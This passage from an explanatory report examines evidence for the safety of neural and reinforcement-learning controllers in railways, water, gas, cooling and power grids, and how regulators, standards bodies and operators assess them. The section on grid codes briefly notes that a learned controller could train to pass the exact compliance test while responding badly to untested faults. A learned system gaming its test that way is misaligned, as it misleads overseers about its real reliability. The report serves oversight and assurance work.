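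Some physical evidence supports recovery measures. Liu and colleagues connected real control boards to a real-time emulation of the substations and the wire, then applied six faults lasting half a second or a second. The system recovered every time. But all six faults left it inside the estimated region, with no angle more than 29 degrees from its operating value, so the tests provide little evidence about the region's edge.

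Moving trains also change the operating state. The calculation for five substations takes 39 minutes, and a train at 100 kilometres an hour travels 65 kilometres in that time, so an operator would have to prepare certificates in advance for a range of train positions. The model holds voltages constant and omits current limits and relays. These simplifications can invalidate a certificate for a railway, as they can for a grid.

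The same check could cover a neural policy if L_f included the policy's slope. However, a steeper policy needs a finer mesh, and halving the spacing for five substations multiplies the number of points by 32.

### Water networks

Water utilities use their tanks to shift pumping to hours when electricity is cheap or clean, so water levels rise and fall over the day. A controller that always returned a tank quickly to one level would prevent this. *Gym4ReaL* (2025), a set of test problems for reinforcement learning, therefore scores pump controllers on the share of demand they meet and the risk of overflow. Pressure also matters, because low pressure leaves customers with too little water and high pressure can burst pipes.

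A neural controller for water tanks already has a formal guarantee, from Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning-Augmented Online Control for Decarbonizing Water Infrastructures*. Each hour a network decides how much water to pump into a tank on the roof of a building. A trusted conventional controller runs alongside it on a simulated copy of the tank. The risk in each hour is a weighted sum of the squared distance from half full and the squared pumping energy. If R_h is the network's accumulated risk up to hour h and R_h† is that of the trusted controller, the guarantee is

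$$R_h \le (1+\lambda)\,R_h^{\dagger}$$

at every hour, for every possible sequence of demand and however bad the network is. The operator chooses λ.

Checking this inequality hour by hour is not enough, because the network might use up its whole allowance and leave its tank nearly empty while the simulated tank is half full. In the next hour the trusted controller would add almost no risk, and no action could keep the network within its allowance. Yang and colleagues therefore hold back part of the allowance, in proportion to the squared difference between the two tank levels. They prove that the trusted controller's action is then always permitted, whereas many one-step safety filters can't guarantee that any permitted action remains.

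They simulated 20 buildings for a year, then repeated the test with random noise added to the demand:

| Controller | Average energy cost, normal demand | Worst risk ratio, normal demand | Worst risk ratio, noisy demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted controller | $7,344 | 2.04 | 4.09 |
| Network alone | $6,169 | 6.17 | 11.00 |
| Network with guarantee, λ = 0.4 | $6,872 | 2.76 | 4.36 |
| Network with guarantee, λ = 0.8 | $6,690 | 3.40 | 5.68 |

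The ratios must refer to a common benchmark, since the trusted controller has a ratio of 2.04. With λ = 0.4, the guaranteed limit is 1.4 times that, or 2.86, and the worst case was 2.76. The network kept about 40 per cent of the savings it made when unsupervised.

This guarantee assumes no particular distribution of disturbances, which is an advantage over a recovery rate. But it only limits the network's risk relative to the trusted controller's, so if the trusted controller would let the tank run dry, the network may do so too. Noisy demand doubled the trusted controller's worst ratio, which raised the risk the network is allowed to take. The simulations did not include pump failures or burst pipes.

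Physical tests are rare. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning Control for Water Distribution Networks*, Ledesma (2022) trained a pressure controller on a small laboratory network with an elevated tank. A supervisor overruled the controller whenever the supervisor predicted that the system would leave a safe area. The learned policy was linear, so it avoided most of the difficulties of neural policies. *Neuro-Symbolic Pump Scheduling* pairs a neural policy with a rule-based supervisor and reports preliminary results showing better compliance with safety limits. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Pressure Optimization* uses a calibrated model of a network in Abu Dhabi.

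Conventional control sets a high standard here. *A Robust Predictive Control Method for Pump Scheduling in Water Distribution Networks* (Ürkmez, Kallesøe and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that plans pumping to respect tank limits for all forecast errors within stated bounds. On a model of the Danish town of Randers, the method kept within limits better than two other predictive controllers at comparable cost.

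### Gas networks

A gas pipeline stores gas by compressing it, so it holds less gas when the pressure falls. Demand varies during the day, and operators steer the network from one state to another as customers change their bookings, so the target state changes over time. *Fast and Reliable Transient Simulation and Continuous Optimization of Large-Scale Gas Networks* (2020) simulates these transitions. *Linear System Analysis and Optimal Control of Natural Gas Dynamics* (2023) allows for a moving target by linearising the flow around a nominal state that may be steady or changing, and proves that the linearised system is stable.

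Small disturbances therefore die out, at least in that model, but it is harder to establish whether the pressure stays high enough until they do. If it doesn't, the operator may be unable to make all deliveries. *Optimal Control of Transient Flow in Natural Gas Networks* (2015) minimises unmet deliveries, and these would also be a sensible measure of failure for a learned controller.

Adebiyi, Ferrando and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Control of Dynamic Gas Networks Using Gaussian Processes with Chance-Constraint Reformulation*, come closest to such a controller. They train a statistical model to predict the smallest pressure margin that a day's compressor schedule will leave, together with the uncertainty of that prediction. An optimiser then looks for a cheap schedule whose risk of breaching the pressure limit is below a declared tolerance. In the simplest case, with normally distributed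 errors, a 5 per cent tolerance requires

$$\mu \ge 1.64\,\sigma,$$

where μ is the predicted margin and σ its standard deviation. A predicted margin of 0.5 bar would pass with a standard deviation of 0.3 bar but fail with 0.4.

Such a model can be accurate on average and still mislead, because the optimiser tends to pick schedules whose margin the model overestimates. Adebiyi and colleagues therefore test the model on the schedules the optimiser selects and add the results to its data. This brought the risk back under control in steady operation at every tolerance they studied. When flows changed over time, the hourly predictions remained too optimistic, but an extra correction brought the violation rates closer to the declared tolerances. The declared risk in a gas certificate therefore needs a separate check on the chosen schedules.

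No published study seems to test a neural policy that controls pipeline pressure against a large disturbance, such as the loss of a compressor station, or to provide a formal guarantee for one. *Natural-gas storage modelling by deep reinforcement learning* (2025) trains a policy to trade stored gas in a simulated market. Its results cover profits, prices and market failures, not pipeline pressure.

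### Cooling

Cooling has the best field evidence. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reported energy savings of about 9 and 13 per cent at two commercial sites. The learned controller chose set points for the existing controllers. It handed control back to them when no safe action was available, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026).

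In *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Zhan, Zhu and colleagues let a neural policy set the fans and water valves directly. They trained it without a simulator, on 15 to 20 months of operating records from two server rooms in a Chinese data centre. The operator first let it control four of the cooling units in a room, then six, then all ten or eleven. During 2024 it ran for more than 2,000 hours, sending new commands every five minutes. For each kilowatt-hour the servers used, the cooling units used 14 to 21 per cent less energy than under conventional control, and the air supplied to the servers stayed below its 25 °C limit.

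Going 2,000 hours without a breach would still be compatible with an average of one every four weeks, if breaches occurred at random at a constant rate. The largest disturbance Zhan and colleagues show is a sharp fall and rise in the load of one server rack. They report no test in which the cooling itself failed, and no formal guarantee. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a review, notes that learned cooling controllers have performed worse in the field when conditions changed.

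The data-centre industry already measures cooling failures by ride-through time, the worst-case time between a loss of cooling and an interruption to the computers. It plays the same role as critical clearing time in a grid. *Resiliency considerations with direct liquid cooling* (Davis and Bizo, 2023) gives typical values after the coolant pumps lose power. Ride-through time is minutes for servers in tanks of liquid. For chips cooled by metal plates, it is about 30 to 60 seconds if the coolant boils and only seconds if it stays liquid. Backup generators can take up to a minute to start, and most data centres have no batteries for the cooling system.

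Servers heat up slowly after a cooling failure only in some designs. *Data Center Direct-to-Chip Liquid Cooling Resiliency*, a research call from the engineering society ASHRAE, gives a time constant of 5 to 10 minutes for air-cooled servers. Fully loaded liquid-cooled servers slowed down to protect themselves about 30 seconds after losing flow. Those servers had a design power of at most 160 watts, and ASHRAE wants tests at up to 1,000 watts per chip, where the time may be much shorter.

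The policy in the Chinese data centre sends the average of its last five outputs, so it takes 20 minutes to respond fully to a sudden change. That suits gradual changes in load but is too slow for a cooling failure, even with air-cooled servers. Fast protection has to come from something else, such as batteries for the pumps. The policy can still affect how long the room takes to overheat after a failure, because it controls the room's normal temperature. If a room warms by 1 degree a minute, a policy that saves energy by running it 4 degrees warmer shortens that time by four minutes. In a two-day comparison, Zhan and colleagues' policy kept the supplied air slightly cooler than conventional control did, so its energy saving did not come from a smaller temperature margin.

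Learned control of liquid cooling is at an earlier stage. *LC-Opt* (2025) provides a simulator and proposes two steps before a controller runs any real equipment: hardware tests, then a period in which engineers only log the controller's decisions.

### Matching the measure to the system

| System | Operating state | Time available after a failure | What failure means | Most useful measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
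| Railway supply | One for each arrangement of trains | A second or less may decide the outcome | Substations lose synchronism | Region of attraction and critical clearing time, with limits and relays included |
| Water | A daily cycle | Often hours for a tank, much less for pressure | Empty or overflowing tank, wrong pressure | Survivability over at least a day, and time to empty |
| Gas | A moving schedule | Depends on the gas stored in the pipes | Low pressure, unmet deliveries | Survivability, and the volume of unmet deliveries |
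| Cooling | A temperature range that depends on load | Seconds to tens of minutes | Overheated or slowed computers | Ride-through time from the temperatures the policy really maintains |

The resilience basin can include all of these, but requiring the same value in every sector would mean little. If every learned controller had to survive 99.9 per cent of disturbances, a grid with 1,000 faults a year would fail about once a year, while a data centre that loses cooling twice a year would fail about once in 500 years. The consequences also differ, because a slowed computer delays a calculation but a town without water pressure may be unable to fight a fire.

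## What evidence do regulators, standards bodies and operators accept?

No regulator seems to have set a required survival rate for learned controllers in any of these sectors. Grid operators have had little need for one, because most of the AI in their control rooms only advises staff. Malik describes real-world use of reinforcement learning on grids as limited and names safety as the fundamental barrier.

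### Where AI acts on grids in 2026

Swissgrid, the Swiss transmission operator, has gone furthest with its Optimizer Autopilot, which orders control energy, the extra power that offsets a mismatch between generation and consumption. According to Steiner's *Artificial intelligence in grid operations*, the tool calculates how much is needed, selects the cheapest offers and activates them without waiting for approval. Swissgrid brought it into regular operation between January and May 2025, and operators still check its results. Steiner does not specify the type of model, so the tool may not be a neural policy.

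The tool started as several master's theses and became a decision aid that control room staff distrusted and hardly used. Swissgrid brought in interns to increase its use, and later the teams agreed to simply try full automation. Steiner mentions no proof, failure rate or recovery test, though a company blog would be unlikely to include such detail.

A Chinese pilot is more relevant because it definitely uses reinforcement learning. On 12 June 2026, a local grid in Xinchang County had too much solar power. Xinhua's *State Grid Zhejiang pilots adaptive dispatch system to enhance grid regulation* (2026) reports that the learned agent sent stop commands to hydropower units and changed how five medium-voltage lines were operated, which ended a reverse flow of power. The report does not mention safeguards or whether a person approved the commands.

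Elsewhere, the software advises people, who control the grid. The Dutch-German operator TenneT uses a program, described in *GridOptions Tool*, that recommends line switching for the next day. The British operator NESO counted 13 transmission operators with partly developed tools of this kind. Most of them rely on support staff to run the simulations and advise the control room. NESO estimates that full automation would cost £50–100 million over several years. In Texas, ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) also presents machine learning as a way to recommend actions to operators. A German municipal utility has developed prototype AI controllers for low-voltage grids, but NS Energy describes a project that tested control in simulation, using data from an industrial estate.

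Nobody seems to have reported a neural policy that controls frequency or voltage on a public transmission grid within seconds. The learned systems that do act make slower decisions, and staff usually have time to correct a mistake.

Operators also judge controllers by criteria that no recovery measure includes. *Implementing Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Grid Voltage Control in Real-World Power Systems* (2024) points out that operators want to correct a voltage with as few interventions as possible. On a 200-bus model with 17 adjustable transformers, a learned agent with no incentive to limit its adjustments moved all 17 in 2,605 of 10,000 random scenarios. A stronger incentive reduced the number of adjustments. An operator would strongly prefer the agent that wears out fewer transformers, even if another had the same recovery rate.

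### The European AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classes an AI system as high-risk if it serves as a safety component in the supply of electricity, gas, heating or water. The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review reports. For AI built into products that already fall under EU safety law, Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the date as 2 August 2028.

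A grid controller may not count as a safety component under the 2024 Act. The Act's preamble describes safety components of infrastructure as systems that directly protect the infrastructure but are not needed for it to function. On that reading, a neural network that sheds load in an emergency would be covered, but one that continuously controls voltage might not be, even though its failure could cause such an emergency.

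For covered systems, the Act mainly requires a documented process. The provider must manage risks, keep technical records, allow for human oversight and achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness. It must also test the system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that it chooses in advance to suit the intended purpose. For critical infrastructure, the provider can also carry out the conformity assessment itself.

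The Act requires tests but not proof, and it doesn't specify a failure rate or a recovery measure. A provider could therefore choose survivability as its metric and 99.9 per cent as its threshold. An authority would then need to examine the provider's choice of disturbances as closely as the percentage.

Retraining can count as a substantial modification, which requires a new assessment, unless the provider planned and documented the change at the first assessment. A proof that holds for every network whose slope is below a stated limit would suit this exception well, because the provider could use it to specify in advance which retrained versions are acceptable.

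### North American reliability standards

NERC's reliability standards, which are binding on the main grids of the United States, already include a test of recovery, although they do not call it basin stability. The planning standard, TPL-001, requires planners to simulate a list of faults and outages. No generating unit may lose synchronism after a fault that removes a single element, such as one line or generator. Planners must also set a minimum voltage and the longest time that voltage may stay below it after a disturbance.

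In basin-stability terms, the standard tests constrained recovery from a finite list of disturbances. Each case passes or fails, and nobody assigns it a probability. The simulations must include automatic devices that affect the result, so they would have to include a learned voltage controller. The standard would then test the closed loop, but only for the listed events and the operating conditions that planners chose.

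Another standard, PRC-012, covers automatic schemes that trip generators, shed load or reconfigure the grid in an emergency. The owner must submit the design for review before the scheme enters service, and later test that it works. NERC defines such a scheme by the predetermined conditions it detects. That definition suits a relay that trips a generator when two named lines are open. A neural policy responds to a continuous range of measurements, so its owner would find it hard to list the conditions under which it acts.

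Cybersecurity standards require documented security controls. In March 2026, the federal regulator FERC (2026) approved CIP-003-11, which strengthens protection for the computer systems that NERC rates as low-impact. Such rules make it harder to falsify a controller's measurements but do not limit how the controller responds to false measurements.

Guidance on AI itself is voluntary. NERC's papers on AI in real-time operation, unlike its standards, are not binding. Idaho National Laboratory's *Cognito Workbook 2026* (2026) takes utilities through a documented two-phase review, with more rigorous checks where failure would have worse consequences. The first phase assesses the opportunity and the risk, and a utility can stop there or go on to plan the implementation.

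### Grid codes

Grid codes set the conditions for connecting a plant, and they are the rules most easily applied to a neural policy. The European code, Regulation 2016/631, requires larger plants to stay connected while the voltage follows a stated curve during and after a fault. The transmission operator also specifies how much power a plant must restore afterwards, and how soon. Owners show compliance through tests, simulations or equipment certificates. PRC-029 is a comparable North American standard for inverters.

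These codes do define a recovery measure, but it applies to a single plant, not the grid. They also base compliance on the plant's behaviour at its terminals, so an inverter running a neural policy would undergo the same tests as any other.

That makes the tests easy to apply but also easy to train for. A neural controller could learn to handle the exact voltage curve in the code and still respond badly to a shallower dip that lasts longer. A conventional controller could also be designed too narrowly around the test, but a simple rule usually responds similarly to similar faults. A better test for a neural controller would draw the depth, duration and distortion of the voltage dip at random and keep the draws secret until the controller is final. Distortion matters because a clean dip would not have exposed the frequency measurement error that tripped Californian solar plants in 2016.

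### Failure rates in functional safety

Functional safety deals with control equipment whose failure could injure people, such as in chemical plants. The main international standard, IEC 61508, is unusual among these rules in stating numerical failure rates. It defines four safety integrity levels, each setting a maximum rate of dangerous failures per hour for functions that work continuously.

To compare these rates with sampling, suppose a learned controller faces 1,000 disturbances a year and every failure to recover is dangerous. With no failures in N simulated disturbances, the 95 per cent upper bound on the hourly rate is

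$$\frac{3}{N}\cdot\frac{1000}{8760}.$$

For level 2, this has to be below one in a million, so N has to be at least about 340,000. The processor times below use the speeds that Nauck and colleagues reported for a 100-node grid and for their model of Texas:

| Level | Maximum dangerous failures per hour | Average time between failures at that rate | Clean runs needed | Processor hours, 100 nodes | Processor hours, Texas model |
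|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻⁵ | 11 years | 34,000 | 1.5 | 2,300 |
| 2 | 10⁻⁶ | 114 years | 340,000 | 15 | 23,000 |
| 3 | 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 years | 3.4 million | 150 | 230,000 |
| 4 | 10⁻⁸ | 11,400 years | 34 million | 1,500 | 2.3 million |

The first two levels are achievable even for the large grid if the simulator and the distribution of disturbances are right. At level 4, an error in either is far more likely than the failure being measured. For example, if one disturbance in a million triggers a relay that the simulator leaves out, and the grid then fails, that alone makes the real failure rate about 10⁻⁷ per hour.

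Such a result would not qualify the controller for a safety integrity level anyway. IEC 61508 applies the numerical rates to random hardware failures, such as a component that burns out. A badly trained network is a design error, which the standard classes as a systematic failure. It prescribes development and checking methods to prevent these failures. The methods become stricter at higher levels and include tracing the program back to its requirements, which nobody can do for an individual weight in a neural network. The 2010 edition advises against using AI to correct faults at any level above the lowest.

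Newer guidance is more open to AI. ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in 2024, distinguishes between AI that engineers can assess with existing safety standards, AI that needs additional methods, and AI for which no adequate methods are known. It also discusses using a supervisor to keep an AI component within safe limits, much like the filters and fallback controllers described earlier. As a technical report, it contains no binding requirements.

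The process industries often avoid the problem by keeping the safety function out of the ordinary controller. Under their standard, IEC 61511, engineers may not assume a dangerous failure rate below one per 100,000 hours for a controller not built to safety rules, and a separate protection system must provide the rest of the required risk reduction. A neural policy could replace the ordinary controller in such a design.

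This arrangement is harder to copy on a grid. Shutting down a chemical plant usually makes it safe. On a grid, relays that disconnect generators or consumers to protect equipment can spread a disturbance, as they did in Spain, and can leave a country without power even when they work as designed.

### EPRI's SAFERai.power

None of these rules specifies what evidence a utility should request from a vendor of AI controllers. EPRI's *SAFERai* describes SAFERai.power, an initiative the research institute announced in August 2026 to fill this gap. T&D World lists 28 founding members. Most are utilities, such as Duke Energy and Pacific Gas & Electric, but they also include NERC, the grid operators PJM and MISO, Microsoft and Nvidia.

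The initiative plans three products. The first is a risk framework that classifies uses of AI by consequence and autonomy. The second is a set of evidence templates, with separate files for the supplier and the utility, because a sound product can be unsafe with the wrong permissions or settings. The third is an open-source toolkit for doing the assessment.

The work is at an early stage. EPRI plans a charter and a first evidence format in the first six months, then test protocols and pilots. Version 1.0 and templates for safety and reliability cases should follow in months 13 to 18, and the complete toolkit in 2028. Members pay $15,000 to $40,000 a year and contribute about 80 hours of expert time.

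EPRI distinguishes advisory systems, supervised action, guarded autonomy and exceptional autonomous use. It intends the safeguards to become stronger as a system gains authority. The evidence file will also state what triggers a reassessment, and a utility could include the conditions that void a certificate among those triggers.

EPRI's framework, as planned so far, is a documented process supported by tests. It lists stability as something AI could damage but does not specify a recovery measure, a required proof or a failure rate. EPRI links the framework to the AI Act and to standards for cybersecurity and AI management, but not to IEC 61508, the standard that engineers have the most experience using to relate evidence to the severity of a failure. The test protocols have not been written yet, so they could still include recovery measures.

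### What a safety argument would look like

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It divides the main claim into smaller ones until each has evidence of its own. The main claim could be that the single generator loses synchronism less than once in 300 years when a neural policy controls its battery.

Suppose again that the controller faces 1,000 disturbances a year. The earlier combination of a proof for 99 per cent of them and 10,000 failure-free simulations of the rest puts the failure rate below three per million disturbances. That keeps the expected number of failures below 0.003 a year, or about 3.4 × 10⁻⁷ an hour, which would be within the limit for level 2.

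The share of disturbances inside the proved region needs evidence too, preferably from fault records. If the true share is 95 per cent, the bound rises fivefold to 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ an hour, which meets only level 1. The expected time between failures falls from about 330 years to 67, and the main claim no longer holds.

A hardware test checks whether the equipment behaves like the model. It can measure the battery's delay and power limit and reveal mistakes in how the software processes a distorted measurement. If the proof assumes an instant response and the test finds a delay of 0.05 seconds, the engineer has to repeat the proof and the simulations with that delay.

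Hardware tests can't establish the failure rate directly because they run in real time. Thirty faults without a failure only show that the rate is below about 10 per cent. At 20 seconds per fault, the 340,000 failure-free runs needed for level 2 would take almost 80 days of continuous testing, which is conceivable on an emulated grid but not on a real one.

The argument also needs evidence for conditions outside its assumptions, such as a proof for the simpler controller that takes over when a line opens. Without such a fallback, the claim of one failure in 300 years applies only while both the line and the measurements are sound, and they are most likely to fail during a large disturbance.

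### Proof first or trials first?

People who want guarantees before deployment argue that training alone cannot make a controller safe. Malik, for example, wants a shield to enforce safety at run time instead of having the controller learn it from rewards, so the shield is the part that must be proven to work. The argument for guarantees is strongest for fast control, because no operator can override an inverter that acts in a tenth of a second.

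Operators can instead increase a system's authority gradually, as Swissgrid did. The European research project AI4REALNET develops AI for electricity, railways and air traffic, and CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NetWork operation* describes three levels of automation, starting with full human control. Even the project's autonomous systems rely on human supervision, according to Enlit World's *AI-powered grid assistant goes open source*. *A Pioneering Roadmap for ML-Driven Algorithmic Advancements in Electrical Networks* (2024), a survey of 110 experts, concludes that operators need a research environment that allows faster development with AI while keeping testing and safety standards high.

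Trials have an advantage over proofs because they use the actual grid, including its unknown settings. NS Energy reports that German distribution operators often know very little about the state of individual lines. A proof about a low-voltage grid may therefore rely on a model that doesn't match the actual grid.

Trials reveal little about rare events. A controller that runs for eighteen months without a failure could still have an average failure rate of one every six months. Human override helps only if staff notice the problem and have time to act, and they may get less practice as the automation improves.

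A trial of one controller also can't show what happens when many are in use. RAND's *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid* describes thousands of simulations in which the performance of the whole grid began to slip as more operators adopted AI. Operators with AI chose from a wider range of actions, and those without it struggled to respond to unexpected moves. These results don't come from a real grid, but they are a good reason to study operators as a group before each stage of a rollout.

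Saman Zonouz, a security researcher quoted in Georgia Tech's *GT Cybersecurity Expert Helping to Chart the Future of AI* (2026), wants a grid that keeps operating safely even when its AI fails or an attacker takes it over. Nobody would then have to build an AI that never fails.

For slow decisions such as ordering control energy, staged trials with human override seem reasonable, because a person can usually correct a mistake in time. Fast control needs at least a modest guarantee before the first trial. For example, if the generator's battery can supply or absorb at most 0.02, or 2 per cent of the turbine's power, damping keeps the speed deviation within about 0.25, the typical limit in a large grid, even when the battery's neural policy always pushes in the worst direction. In ordinary operation, the utility could then test any policy on this battery without having to trust it.

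The cap would have to cover all the learned controllers on the generator together. Ten such batteries acting in the same direction could supply or absorb 0.2, enough to drive the generator out of synchronism without any fault on the line.
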